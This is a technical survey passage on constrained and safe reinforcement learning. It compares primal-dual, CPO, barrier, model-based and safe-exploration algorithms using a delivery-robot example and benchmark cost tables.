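Ding and colleagues prove convergence for two methods that update the policy and the Lagrange multiplier at the same speed. Both proofs assume that some policy satisfies the constraint with some margin. The first method, RPG-PD, adds a small bonus for randomness to the policy's objective, which removes the tie. For any value of the multiplier, the robot then has a single best probability of driving fast on B, and that probability changes smoothly with the multiplier. At each update, the method also shrinks the multiplier by a fraction equal to the step size times a small constant τ.

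The leak makes the policy slightly exceed its budget *d*. The multiplier λ can stay constant only if the excess cost offsets the leak, so the policy settles at a cost of about *d* + τλ. For the robot, with τ = 0.001 and λ near 15, this is about 0.115. If the firm instead gives the algorithm a budget of 0.085, the policy settles at about 0.1. Ding and colleagues prove more generally that tightening the constraint in this way can make the late policies satisfy the original constraint exactly.

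RPG-PD is slow in theory. It needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates, ignoring a logarithmic factor, to get within ε of the best reward and within ε of satisfying the constraint. Making ε ten times smaller takes about a million times as many updates.

Their other method, OPG-PD, takes a trial step, measures how reward and cost would change from there, and then takes the real step from its original position. Anticipating the next value of the Lagrange multiplier damps the oscillations. The number of updates needed to reach error ε grows only with the square of log(1/ε), but the constant depends on the problem and may be large. The proof also requires that episodes can begin in every state and that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often.

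In their numerical comparison, an older primal-dual method oscillated and its last policy violated the constraint. RPG-PD oscillated early on but then settled, and OPG-PD hardly oscillated at all. Their final policies both satisfied the constraint, and OPG-PD achieved the highest reward. The test problems were small, however, and the main theorems assume that the learner has the exact value of each policy it tries. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* proves last-iterate convergence for a similar regularised scheme with any number of constraints, also assuming exact values.

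Engineers have approached the same problem through control theory. The standard Lagrange multiplier is a running sum of past excess costs, which control engineers call integral control. PID Lagrangian, which Adam Stooke and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a term for the current excess and another for how fast it is changing, so the multiplier can adjust before the sum builds up. In the comparison by Ding and colleagues, PID Lagrangian hardly oscillated but achieved far less reward than the best method. The comparison used the same step size for every method, so better tuning might have helped PID Lagrangian.

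*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the overall disturbance to the cost and adjusts the Lagrange multiplier to compensate. The ordinary and PID multiplier updates are special cases of its formula. It reports less oscillation during training, though only in simulation.

### Bounding each update

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), the 2017 method of Joshua Achiam and colleagues, doesn't wait for a price to rise. At each update, it looks for the new policy with the most reward among those that it predicts will stay within the budget. For a new policy π′, the prediction is

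C(π) + E[ A(*s*, *a*) ] / (1 − γ),

where A(*s*, *a*) is the extra cost of taking action *a* in state *s*, compared with following the current policy π. The states in this average come from the current policy's visits and the actions from the new policy.

The prediction can be wrong because the new policy may visit different states. CPO therefore limits how far the action probabilities can move in one update, measured by their average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. If the limit is δ and the predicted cost is within the budget, the true cost is at most

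*d* + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest average value of A, ignoring its sign, that the new policy has in any state.

For the delivery robot, γ is zero, so the extra term vanishes. With exact estimates and a feasible policy to start from, CPO would move towards a 0.45 probability of driving fast on B without ever exceeding the budget. The bound is very loose for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, it allows a cost of 140 above the budget. The true excess is usually much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that.

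In practice, the algorithm lacks even this bound. The exact update is impractical to solve for a large neural network, so CPO uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence. It estimates all of them from samples, then shrinks the step if a check on the same data fails. Sampling error alone can hide a breach. In a batch of 100 deliveries, the measured collision rate has a standard error of about 0.03, so a policy with a true cost of 0.13 can easily appear to meet a budget of 0.1. If the first policy is already over budget, a small step may not be enough to bring it back within budget, so CPO ignores reward and takes steps meant only to reduce the cost.

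### What standard algorithms cost in tests

Measurements by Mani and colleagues show that CPO does not enforce the constraint exactly at each step, although they describe it as doing so. They trained four algorithms on simulated tasks and recorded the cost over the whole of training. In two tasks from the Safety Gym benchmark, a robot moves to a goal or presses buttons while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 10 per episode. Episodes there normally last 1,000 steps, so the table gives the cost per 1,000 steps. In the driving task, each collision adds to the cost, and the limit is 1 per episode.

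| Algorithm | Reaching a goal: cost | Pressing buttons: cost | Driving: total cost in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 16.1 | 16.4 | 2,715 |
| TRPO with a PID price | 10.9 | 11.3 | 2,471 |
| Sauté RL | 10.8 | 10.9 | 10,170 |
| CRPO | 15.8 | 15.8 | 2,966 |

CRPO alternates between updates that raise reward and updates that lower cost. All four algorithms exceeded the cost limit on average in both Safety Gym tasks, CPO by about 60%. After incurring 2,715 units of cost in the driving task, CPO still completed only 9% of its drives. In the goal task, the two algorithms that stayed closest to the limit also earned the least reward.

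Training doesn't always end with a feasible policy either. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026), in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, tested trained policies on 22 tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, with a cost budget of 25 per episode. They trained each algorithm five times on each task and ran 1,000 test episodes per trained policy. The table shows the average cost on seven of the tasks, with 95% confidence intervals. They did not test CPO.

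| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | SAC-Lagrangian | SAC with PID | TD3-Lagrangian | TD3 with PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 17.3 ± 1.3 | 146.0 ± 89.6 | 3.0 ± 7.5 | 19.6 ± 13.4 | 6.3 ± 4.1 |
| Hopper | 23.5 ± 15.4 | 63.5 ± 72.7 | 63.5 ± 62.0 | 53.1 ± 35.7 | 39.3 ± 43.4 |
| PointGoal1 | 21.1 ± 2.4 | 24.2 ± 10.8 | 29.6 ± 8.7 | 29.8 ± 6.5 | 20.8 ± 3.7 |
| CarGoal1 | 22.6 ± 2.8 | 31.7 ± 14.0 | 35.6 ± 3.1 | 27.6 ± 8.6 | 29.9 ± 14.1 |
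| CarButton2 | 52.7 ± 15.2 | 32.4 ± 8.0 | 20.4 ± 12.2 | 33.6 ± 4.5 | 24.6 ± 13.0 |
| CarCircle1 | 22.8 ± 5.4 | 30.1 ± 14.4 | 86.7 ± 158.6 | 29.1 ± 3.5 | 21.8 ± 12.0 |
| CarPush1 | 24.5 ± 7.1 | 20.0 ± 17.3 | 16.4 ± 2.4 | 18.2 ± 16.4 | 22.3 ± 7.4 |
| Tasks above 25, out of 22 | 10 | 13 | 11 | 16 | 9 |

These counts overstate how badly the algorithms did. The best policy under a binding constraint uses the whole budget, so an algorithm that aims for exactly 25 will end up slightly above it about half the time. For the three plain Lagrangian algorithms, the confidence interval excludes 25 for only nine of the 39 averages above it. But some failures were severe, such as PPO-Lagrangian on CarButton2, which used more than twice the budget and earned almost no reward. The wide intervals also matter, because a firm that trains once gets a single run, not the average of five. Setting the multiplier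 with a PID controller reduced the number of tasks over budget from 13 to 11 with SAC and from 16 to 9 with TD3.

A policy whose average cost is within the budget can still exceed the budget in many episodes. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also trained a version of their agent that constrains only the average cost. On CarGoal1, where the budget was 25, its average cost was 19.2, but 29% of its episodes exceeded the budget, and those episodes averaged a cost of 48. Their full method, which penalises only the cost above the budget in each episode, reduced the share of episodes over budget to 9%, while the reward fell from 36.7 to 33.3.

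### What the deployment guarantee covers

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues state the usual kind of guarantee precisely. For a chosen accuracy ε and failure probability δ, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

P( J(π̂) ≥ J* − ε and C(π̂) ≤ *d* + ε ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where J* is the reward of the best feasible policy. With several constraints, every one of them must hold to within ε.

The probability is over the data that the learner collects, not over individual deliveries. With δ = 0.05, the chance that a training run returns a policy that misses either target is at most one in 20. C(π̂) is the same average as before, so the guarantee doesn't limit the cost of any single delivery. It also allows the average cost to exceed the budget by up to ε, so a firm that needs to stay within the real limit has to train with a budget of *d* − ε. The guarantee covers only π̂, the policy returned at the end of training,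 and not the policies that the agent runs before then.

The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state, known rewards and costs, and at least one feasible policy. For a learner that can sample every action in every state at will, the number of samples is

(256/ε²) S²A H³ log( 12 (N + 2) S A H / δ ),

with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and N constraints. Constraints are cheap because N appears only inside the logarithm. The other factors are not. The delivery task has five states if we count the depot, the two streets, a collision and a safe arrival. With two actions, three steps, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula asks for about 34 billion samples.

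The firm could estimate the risk of driving fast on B to within 0.02 from about 2,300 drives. The theorem requires far more because its bound must hold for every possible model of that size. A firm that trains on far fewer samples than the theorem requires may well get a good policy, but without this guarantee.

### What voids it

A guarantee about the limit of training, or about an average of policies, doesn't apply to a policy taken from the middle of an oscillation. For the robot, this is the difference between a cost of 0.1 and one of 0.21. Averaging the cost over a window longer than one oscillation smooths the plot and hides the problem, so the engineer has to look at the cost of individual policies.

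The argument can also fail when the policy class is restricted. If the robot's software can only output one fixed action per street, it has four policies to choose from, and the best feasible one earns 7. The lowest upper bound from the Lagrange multiplier is still 8.35, so strong duality fails within this class. The learning loop switches between policies as before, but the software can't represent the mixture that would satisfy the loop's guarantee.

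Less severe restrictions add an error instead. Ding and colleagues extend RPG-PD to policies built from a limited set of features, but to reach an accuracy of ε they require approximation errors on the order of ε⁸, which is 10⁻⁸ at ε = 0.1, up to a constant. They show that the approximation error is zero in some special cases and expect it to be very small for rich classes such as wide neural networks, but an engineer can't easily check this for her own network.

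If the agent trains in a simulator, the guarantee applies to the simulator. Small errors in the simulator can add up over a long episode. Suppose it leaves out a fault that occurs with probability 0.001 at each step and then adds a cost of 1 to every later step. A policy with no cost in the simulator would have a discounted cost of about 9 in the real world at γ = 0.99. More training in the same simulator wouldn't reduce this cost. A change in the distribution of starting states also voids the guarantee, even if the simulator is otherwise perfect.

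The guarantee ends if the agent keeps learning after deployment, because each update produces a new policy that nobody has checked. If the firm deploys "fast only on A" and keeps training it, the robot may be driving fast everywhere one batch later. The firm can still use the new data, but it should train a separate copy, freeze it and test it before release.

Such a test doesn't depend on convergence, the policy class or the simulator, as long as the firm runs the frozen policy under real conditions. If the robot has about 84 collisions or fewer in 1,000 independent deliveries, the firm can be 95% confident that the expected cost is below 0.1. A policy whose expected cost equals the budget would nearly always fail. If the firm aims for 0.08, it gives up 0.3 in reward, and the policy passes about 70% of the time. But the test itself causes about 80 collisions, in addition to those the robot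 had while learning.

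## Limiting violations during training

The learning robot exceeded its collision limit in its first batch because the penalty for a collision started at zero and rose only after collisions occurred. For the limit to hold from the first delivery, every policy the robot runs has to be feasible, including those it runs before it has learned anything. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes this requirement as the essential difference between safe exploration and safe reinforcement learning in general.

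### Why safe learning needs prior knowledge

Suppose the robot has never driven fast on street B. The collision probability there could be 0.05 or 0.4, and the robot can't work out which from its records, because they would be the same in either case. Driving fast everywhere has an expected cost of 0.035 in the first case and 0.21 in the second, so the robot can't rule out a breach before it tries driving fast there.

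If slow driving is equally unfamiliar, the robot has no safe choice. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) observe in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that such an agent can't certify any state as safe at the start, so nothing would constrain its first action. For the same reason, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed" in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

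A learner can satisfy an expected-cost constraint from the start of training with only a little prior knowledge. Suppose the firm knows that slow driving never leads to a collision and that a delivery can cost at most 1. The robot can then drive fast on B with probability 0.2 and slowly otherwise. Even if every fast drive on B ended in a collision, the expected cost would be 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

If a safe policy has a known cost *c*₀ below the budget *d*, and an episode can cost at most *H*, the agent can try any other policy in each episode with probability ε, and run the safe policy otherwise, as long as (1 − ε) *c*₀ + ε*H* ≤ *d*. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) reports that papers which achieve zero violation with a safe fallback generally rely on a limit on the violation at each step and a baseline policy with a known amount of slack.

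A stricter constraint leaves less room for exploration. If the limit applies to each street separately, the robot may drive fast on B with probability 0.1. If the firm allows no collisions in any run, that probability is zero, and the robot never learns whether driving fast on B is dangerous.

Under an expected-cost constraint, "zero constraint violation" doesn't mean zero collisions, only that no policy exceeds the budget on average.

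### Starting from a known safe policy

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, start from a safe policy whose cost is known. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, assumes that the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, rewards or costs. Before each episode, it computes an error margin for every action in every state,

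β = √(*Z* / *N*), with *Z* = log(16 S²A*HK* / δ).

*N* is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state at that step, *K* is the number of episodes, *H* is now the number of steps in each episode, and δ is the allowed probability of failure. The cost of each step is at most 1, so the total cost of an episode is still at most *H*.

The algorithm then overestimates both cost and reward. It adds (1 + *H*S)β to the measured cost, where the 1 covers errors in the cost itself and *H*S covers errors in the transition probabilities. With probability at least 1 − δ, these additions are large enough everywhere at once, so any policy whose overestimated cost is within the budget is feasible. A linear program picks the one with the highest overestimated reward among these policies. Overestimating reward leads the agent to try actions it has rarely taken, while overestimating cost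 rules out those that might exceed the budget.

At first the margins are so wide that even the safe policy fails the test. The agent runs this policy anyway, because its true cost is known, until its overestimated cost drops below the midpoint between *c*₀ and *d*. Policies close to the safe one then pass too, and more policies pass as the margins shrink. For example, once the robot has measured its other actions well, it may drive fast on B with probability 0.18 / *u*, where *u* is its upper estimate of the collision probability there. The permitted probability of driving fast is 0.2 when *u* = 0.9 and rises to the optimal 0.45 as *u* falls to 0.4.

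With probability at least 1 − δ, all *K* policies keep their expected cost within the budget. This is still an average over starts, so street B can exceed 0.1 throughout training. Ignoring logarithms and a term that doesn't depend on *K*, the total loss in reward is at most of the order

*H*³ √(S³A*K*) / (*d* − *c*₀).

The loss per episode shrinks as training goes on, but a safe policy with half the slack doubles the bound.

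The waiting period can be long. If the firm plans 200,000 deliveries with δ = 0.05 and uses "slow everywhere" as its safe policy, then under the formulas the robot drives slowly for about the first 144,000 and loses 3.35 in reward on each. Most of that delay comes from the allowance for unknown transition probabilities, which a one-step task doesn't need. Without that allowance, the wait would be about 16,000 deliveries.

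### When nobody knows which policy is safe

If the firm knows that a policy with cost *c*₀ exists but not which policy it is, it can use OptPess-PrimalDual, a primal-dual method from Liu and colleagues. The method uses a budget slightly below the real one, and the gap shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes so far. The tighter budget makes the penalty for a collision rise faster in the early updates.

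OptPess-PrimalDual has a weaker guarantee. With high probability, its total violation stays below a constant however long training lasts. For most of the earlier algorithms that Liu and colleagues compare, the bound on violation grows as √*K*. The exception, C-UCRL, achieves zero violation with high probability but needs to know the transition probabilities in advance. The constant for OptPess-PrimalDual limits only weak regret. Liu and colleagues add up the excess costs before setting negative totals to zero, so cautious episodes cancel out dangerous ones. The constant can also be large. For the robot, it is of the order of 1,600 excess collisions even before including a logarithm and unspecified multipliers, so the bound is of little use for a short training run.

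*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confines violations to an initial estimation phase. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy after that phase is safe, and the total violation is at most the length of the phase times the largest violation a policy can have. A firm would probably prefer this to a limit on the net total violation, because it would know when the dangerous period ends and could arrange supervision or insurance for that period.

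### Keeping a distance from the limit

The methods above keep counts for every state and action, which is impossible for a robot with a camera. Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, instead adjust the parameters of a policy directly. They start from a feasible policy and maximise

J(π) + η log(*d* − C(π)),

where η is a small positive number. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the budget, so it acts as a barrier.

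The barrier works like a Lagrange multiplier that doesn't have to be learned. In the gradient, it penalises each unit of cost by η / (*d* − C(π)), which grows without bound as the remaining margin shrinks. The robot's policy settles where this penalty equals 15. With η = 0.15, that leaves a margin of 0.01, so the robot drives fast on B with probability 0.4 and earns 8.2, which is 0.15 below the optimum. A smaller η brings the policy closer to both the optimum and the cost limit.

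A barrier doesn't prevent violations if a single update is large enough to cross it. Ni and Kamgarpour therefore use sampled episodes to make a cautious lower estimate of the margin left before the limit, and choose a step too small to use it up. This requires a known bound on how quickly cost can change with the policy's parameters. The proof also assumes that, near the limit, some direction always moves the policy away from every constraint it is close to breaking. Without this assumption, a policy can end up so close to the limit that measuring the remaining margin takes an enormous number of episodes.

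Under these conditions, every policy in training is feasible with probability at least 1 − *mT*δ, where *m* is the number of constraints and *T* the number of updates. For 95% confidence over 1,000 updates with one constraint, the firm has to set δ to 0.00005. Such a small δ is practical because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. As with OptPess-LP, the guarantee covers the expected cost averaged over starting states.

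Ni and Kamgarpour's algorithm takes on the order of ε⁻⁶ samples to get within ε of the best reward, compared with ε⁻⁴ for a similar method that guarantees zero violation only on average over its policies. They leave open whether safe exploration requires the extra samples or whether their algorithm and analysis are responsible.

Their guarantee on reward also assumes that the policy stays random enough for all its parameters to affect its behaviour. They show that common neural-network policies lose this property as they become deterministic, which is a problem because the best policy for a constrained MDP is deterministic in nearly every state. The safety guarantee doesn't need this assumption. In a small grid-world test, the method stayed safe and converged to the optimal policy, while an earlier barrier method with a fixed step size needed manual tuning to stay safe.

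*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) applies the barrier to agents that learn from people's judgements. No update reduces a margin by more than half of its lower estimate. To find the direction of an update, the agent runs slightly altered policies. The guarantee also covers these policies, which could otherwise violate the constraints.

### Knowing how the danger works

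An engineer may know what makes a machine unsafe without knowing how to make it perform well. Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, give the example of a robot arm that can overheat. Keeping it safe only requires tracking how often the motor has run in the last hour, whatever the arm is reaching for. Similarly, for an electric taxi that must not run out of power, safety depends on location and battery level, while the passenger's destination affects only the reward.

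Simão and colleagues assume that an expert supplies an exact model of the safety-related part of the problem, and the agent learns the rest. Their linear program has two sets of occupancy variables, one for the full problem, with estimated transition probabilities, and one for the safety model, with known probabilities. The budget applies to the second set, and extra equations make the two sets agree.

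The program yields two policies. The abstract policy uses only the variables in the safety model, so its expected cost is guaranteed to be within the budget if that model is correct. The full policy can use everything the agent observes, so it can be optimal, but errors in the estimated probabilities can make it unsafe.

In their smallest example, the agent lands in one of two states, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and must keep its expected cost to 0.1. One action costs 1 and earns 1 only in the first state, while the other costs nothing and earns 1 only in the second. The best full policy always takes the harmless action in the second state and takes the costly one in the first with probability 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. It earns 0.2 on average. The safety model doesn't distinguish the two states, so the abstract policy takes the costly action with probability 0.1 in both and earns 0.18.

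To get from the lower figure to the higher one safely, the algorithm tightens the full policy's budget until the policy is safe in every model consistent with the data. Suppose the probability of the first state could be anywhere from 0.85 to 0.95. A policy computed for 0.85 would have a cost of 0.112 in the worst case, so the algorithm lowers the budget to about 0.089, which brings the worst-case cost down to 0.1. The resulting policy is safe only with high probability, because the true model may lie outside the range. In experiments by Simão and colleagues, the method respected the constraint during training and eventually reached the optimal reward.

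### Always keeping a way back

Bossens and Bishop (2022), in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E4)*, give a stronger guarantee for agents that never restart. With high probability, the expected future cost from the agent's current state is within the budget at all times, not just on average over starting states.

The E4 algorithm counts a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to predict the results accurately. In known states, the agent follows a near-optimal policy if it has one, and otherwise heads for unknown states. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. Before each step, it calculates the worst-case cost of returning to known states, assuming that every step incurs the maximum cost and that the environment is as unfavourable as the data allow. If that cost would use up the exploration budget, the agent switches to an escape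 policy. Once back in known states, it follows a low-cost policy for a while to offset the cost of exploring.

Such planning needs a large budget, because the proof requires *d* to exceed the largest cost per step times one more than the diameter. The diameter is the average number of steps for the hardest journey between two states by the best route. If that journey takes 20 steps and each uses at most one unit of energy, the budget has to be above 21. The delivery robot, with a collision cost of 1 and a budget of 0.1, can't meet this condition. E4 therefore suits gradual harms, such as wear or energy use, much better than rare accidents.

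The number of samples is polynomial, but the number of visits needed before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of the number of states. Doubling the number of states therefore multiplies the required visits to each state by 16.

### Certifying a state from its neighbours

CoLSAFE-MDP, a method by Murali and colleagues, also gives a guarantee for each state, but it limits the danger there directly instead of the expected total. Their example is a Mars rover that can predict where each move will take it but not which ground is safe. The rover measures a noisy safety score wherever it goes, and the true score must stay above a threshold at every step.

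The rover needs a safe place to start and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how quickly the score can change with distance. If the score at one spot is at least 8, the threshold is 5 and the score can change by at most 1.5 per metre, everywhere within 2 metres is safe. The rover may enter a newly certified spot only if it can reach that spot from safe ground and get back. It first explores the edge of the certified area, where it is least certain, and later collects rewards inside that area.

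With probability at least 1 − δ, the rover never enters an unsafe state. The guarantee fails if the designer sets the Lipschitz constant too low, because a cliff may then lie within the "safe" distance. If the constant is too high, the certified area hardly grows. On synthetic grids and real Martian terrain data, the method found nearly three times as many safe states as an older method based on Gaussian processes, with no violations. It was also much faster, because it processes each new measurement in constant time, while the older method's computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

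### Testing each policy in many sampled models

SBSRL, a method by Vignola and colleagues, doesn't assume that the agent knows where its actions lead. It starts from a rough model of the environment and a limit *B* on how wrong that model can be. It draws *M* random variations of the model and allows only policies that stay within a slightly reduced budget in all of them. As data come in, it adjusts each variation to stay within the range that the data support.

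If *M* is large enough, at least one variation is probably very close to the real environment, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe in reality. The theory requires

*M* ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−*n*(*B*²/2 + φ))),

where *n* is the number of state variables and φ is larger the closer the match has to be. With *n* = 4, φ = 1, *B* = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,200 models. If the rough model may be twice as wrong, it is about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the number can be large and say that far fewer models are enough in practice.

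The proof also assumes that the noise is Gaussian and that at least one policy is safe, with some margin, in every environment the initial model allows. Under these assumptions, the expected cost, again averaged over starts and chance events, is within the budget in every episode with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Vignola and colleagues leave limits on individual states to future work.

SBSRL requires each policy used in training to pass through situations where the model is uncertain enough, and it stops training when no safe policy can do so. The final policy is close to the best one that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe policies. The agent won't find a better policy if every path to it passes through unsafe ones.

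In simulation, the agent had to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. Over five training runs per task, SBSRL met the constraint at every iteration and came close to the best reward. A version that checked each policy only in the average model broke the constraint on both tasks.

The researchers also trained a remote-controlled race car to drive around tyres, making 60 control decisions per second. They first trained it on recorded drives to give it the necessary prior knowledge. Over three training runs, the car earned more reward than its starting policy and stayed safe throughout, while the version that relied on the average estimate had higher collision costs. The theorem's guarantee does not cover this experimental result, because the car used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process in the theorem.

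### Learning from safe records

If someone has already recorded enough safe behaviour, the agent can learn without acting. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) trains on data from a behaviour policy that stays in safe states. This policy needn't perform well, but it must vary its actions enough for the agent to find improvements. It can be a hand-written controller that keeps running during training, or a policy that imitates a recorded dataset, in which case training happens entirely offline.

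An agent that has never seen an accident can easily overrate the actions that cause one. Lim and colleagues therefore keep the learned policy close to the behaviour policy π_b by choosing actions with probability proportional to

π_b(*a* | *s*) exp( Q(*s*, *a*) / λ ),

where Q is the estimated value of the action and λ sets how strongly the behaviour policy counts. They smooth π_b slightly so that no action has a probability of exactly zero. This helps the calculation but leaves a gap. If an unsafe action has a smoothed probability of 0.01 and the network overrates it by 5λ relative to a safe action, its weight is 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.5, higher than any equally good safe action could have.

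Lim and colleagues assume that training is safe rather than proving it. If the behaviour policy never enters an unsafe state, the agent does not enter one while it learns. Lim and colleagues admit that this may be hard to ensure, and in practice they allow a small probability of unsafe visits.

They tested the method on two simple tasks, with five training runs each. In a 16-square frozen lake task, it learned faster and more steadily than ordinary Q-learning from the same behaviour policy. In pole balancing with discrete actions, it consistently reached the best score, while most of the other methods failed or were unstable. With continuous actions and only a dataset to learn from, it was too cautious and scored poorly.

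### Lyapunov functions and corrected actions

Before most of these methods, researchers borrowed Lyapunov functions from control theory. In a constrained MDP, such a function gives each state *s* an allowance L(*s*), and the policy must satisfy

Σₐ π(*a* | *s*) [ *c*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) L(*s*′) ] ≤ L(*s*).

The expected cost from *s* then can't exceed L(*s*), so the policy is feasible if the average allowance over the starting states is at most *d*. McMahan's artificial budgets use the same idea. The inequality is hard for a learner to use because it contains transition probabilities the learner doesn't yet know.

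Bossens and Bishop say that Lyapunov methods from 2017 and 2018 are suited to keeping a system stable around a goal, given continuity assumptions. Later papers differ on what Lyapunov methods guarantee, perhaps because they assess different ones. Ni and Kamgarpour say that Lyapunov-based analysis provides safe exploration with high probability but no guarantee on the final reward. Murali and colleagues say that Lyapunov-based methods guarantee constraint satisfaction only after convergence or in expectation.

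Another approach corrects the agent's actions without changing the learning algorithm. Wagener et al. (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, used an intervention mechanism during training and proved safety both during training and after the mechanism was removed. Their agent broke constraints far less often in training than standard methods did. ATACOM, which *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, uses known dynamics and constraints to turn every action into a safe one. It adds variables to the state so that the whole safe region corresponds to a surface called the constraint manifold. The system may move only along this surface, and an extra term pushes it back if it drifts off. This protects each step, but how well depends on how accurately the equations describe the real machine.

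### Training in a simulator

The usual alternative is to let the agent violate the constraint in a simulator, where this harms nobody. Simão and colleagues describe training in a supposedly perfect simulator as the common setting and say that safe exploration is "not a major issue" there. They contrast this with learning in the real environment, where violations count from the start.

A simulator is also a form of prior knowledge, and its errors affect how well the policy meets its constraints at deployment. Suppose the firm's simulator puts the collision probability of fast driving on B at 0.3 instead of 0.4. The best policy in the simulator drives fast there with probability 0.6 and appears to meet the budget exactly. On the real streets, its expected cost is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.13. The robot had no real collisions in training, but it exceeds its budget from the first day of deployment,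 when the firm may have stopped watching closely.

If the firm knows that the simulator's error could be as large as 0.1, it can plan for that by assuming a probability of 0.4 on B, which gives the policy with probability 0.45 and a real cost of 0.1. SBSRL can use such a simulator as its rough starting model and then keep learning safely on the real machine. But somebody still has to justify the error bound, and running more simulated episodes can't do that.

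### Comparing the guarantees

| Method | Knowledge required | Guarantee during training | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | a safe policy and its cost | average cost of every policy within budget, with high probability | long initial period on the safe policy; higher loss bound when slack is small |
| OptPess-PrimalDual | the cost of some safe policy, but not the policy | net total violation below a constant, with high probability | real breaches, which cautious episodes may offset |
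| Log barrier | a feasible starting policy and limits on how fast costs change | average cost of every policy within budget, with high probability | about ε⁻⁶ samples, against ε⁻⁴ for averaged safety |
| AlwaysSafe, abstract policy | an exact model of the safety dynamics | average cost within budget, with certainty if the model is right | lower reward, such as 0.18 instead of 0.2 |
| AlwaysSafe, full policy | the same model, plus data on the rest | average cost within budget, with high probability | a tighter budget until the data improve |
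| E4 | the largest cost per step and a set of models that contains the true one | expected cost within budget from every state, with high probability | a large budget and many visits to each state |
| CoLSAFE-MDP | transitions, safe starting states and a Lipschitz constant | every visited state safe, with high probability | no reward from places without a certified route |
| SBSRL | a rough model with an error bound and a policy safe in all its variations | average cost within budget in every episode, with high probability | many sampled models; better policies may stay out of reach |
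| Safe-Support Q-Learning | a safe behaviour policy or safe recorded data | no unsafe states, by assumption | low reward when the data are limited |
| Simulator training | an accurate simulator | no real violations, because there are no real episodes | the simulator's errors appear at deployment |
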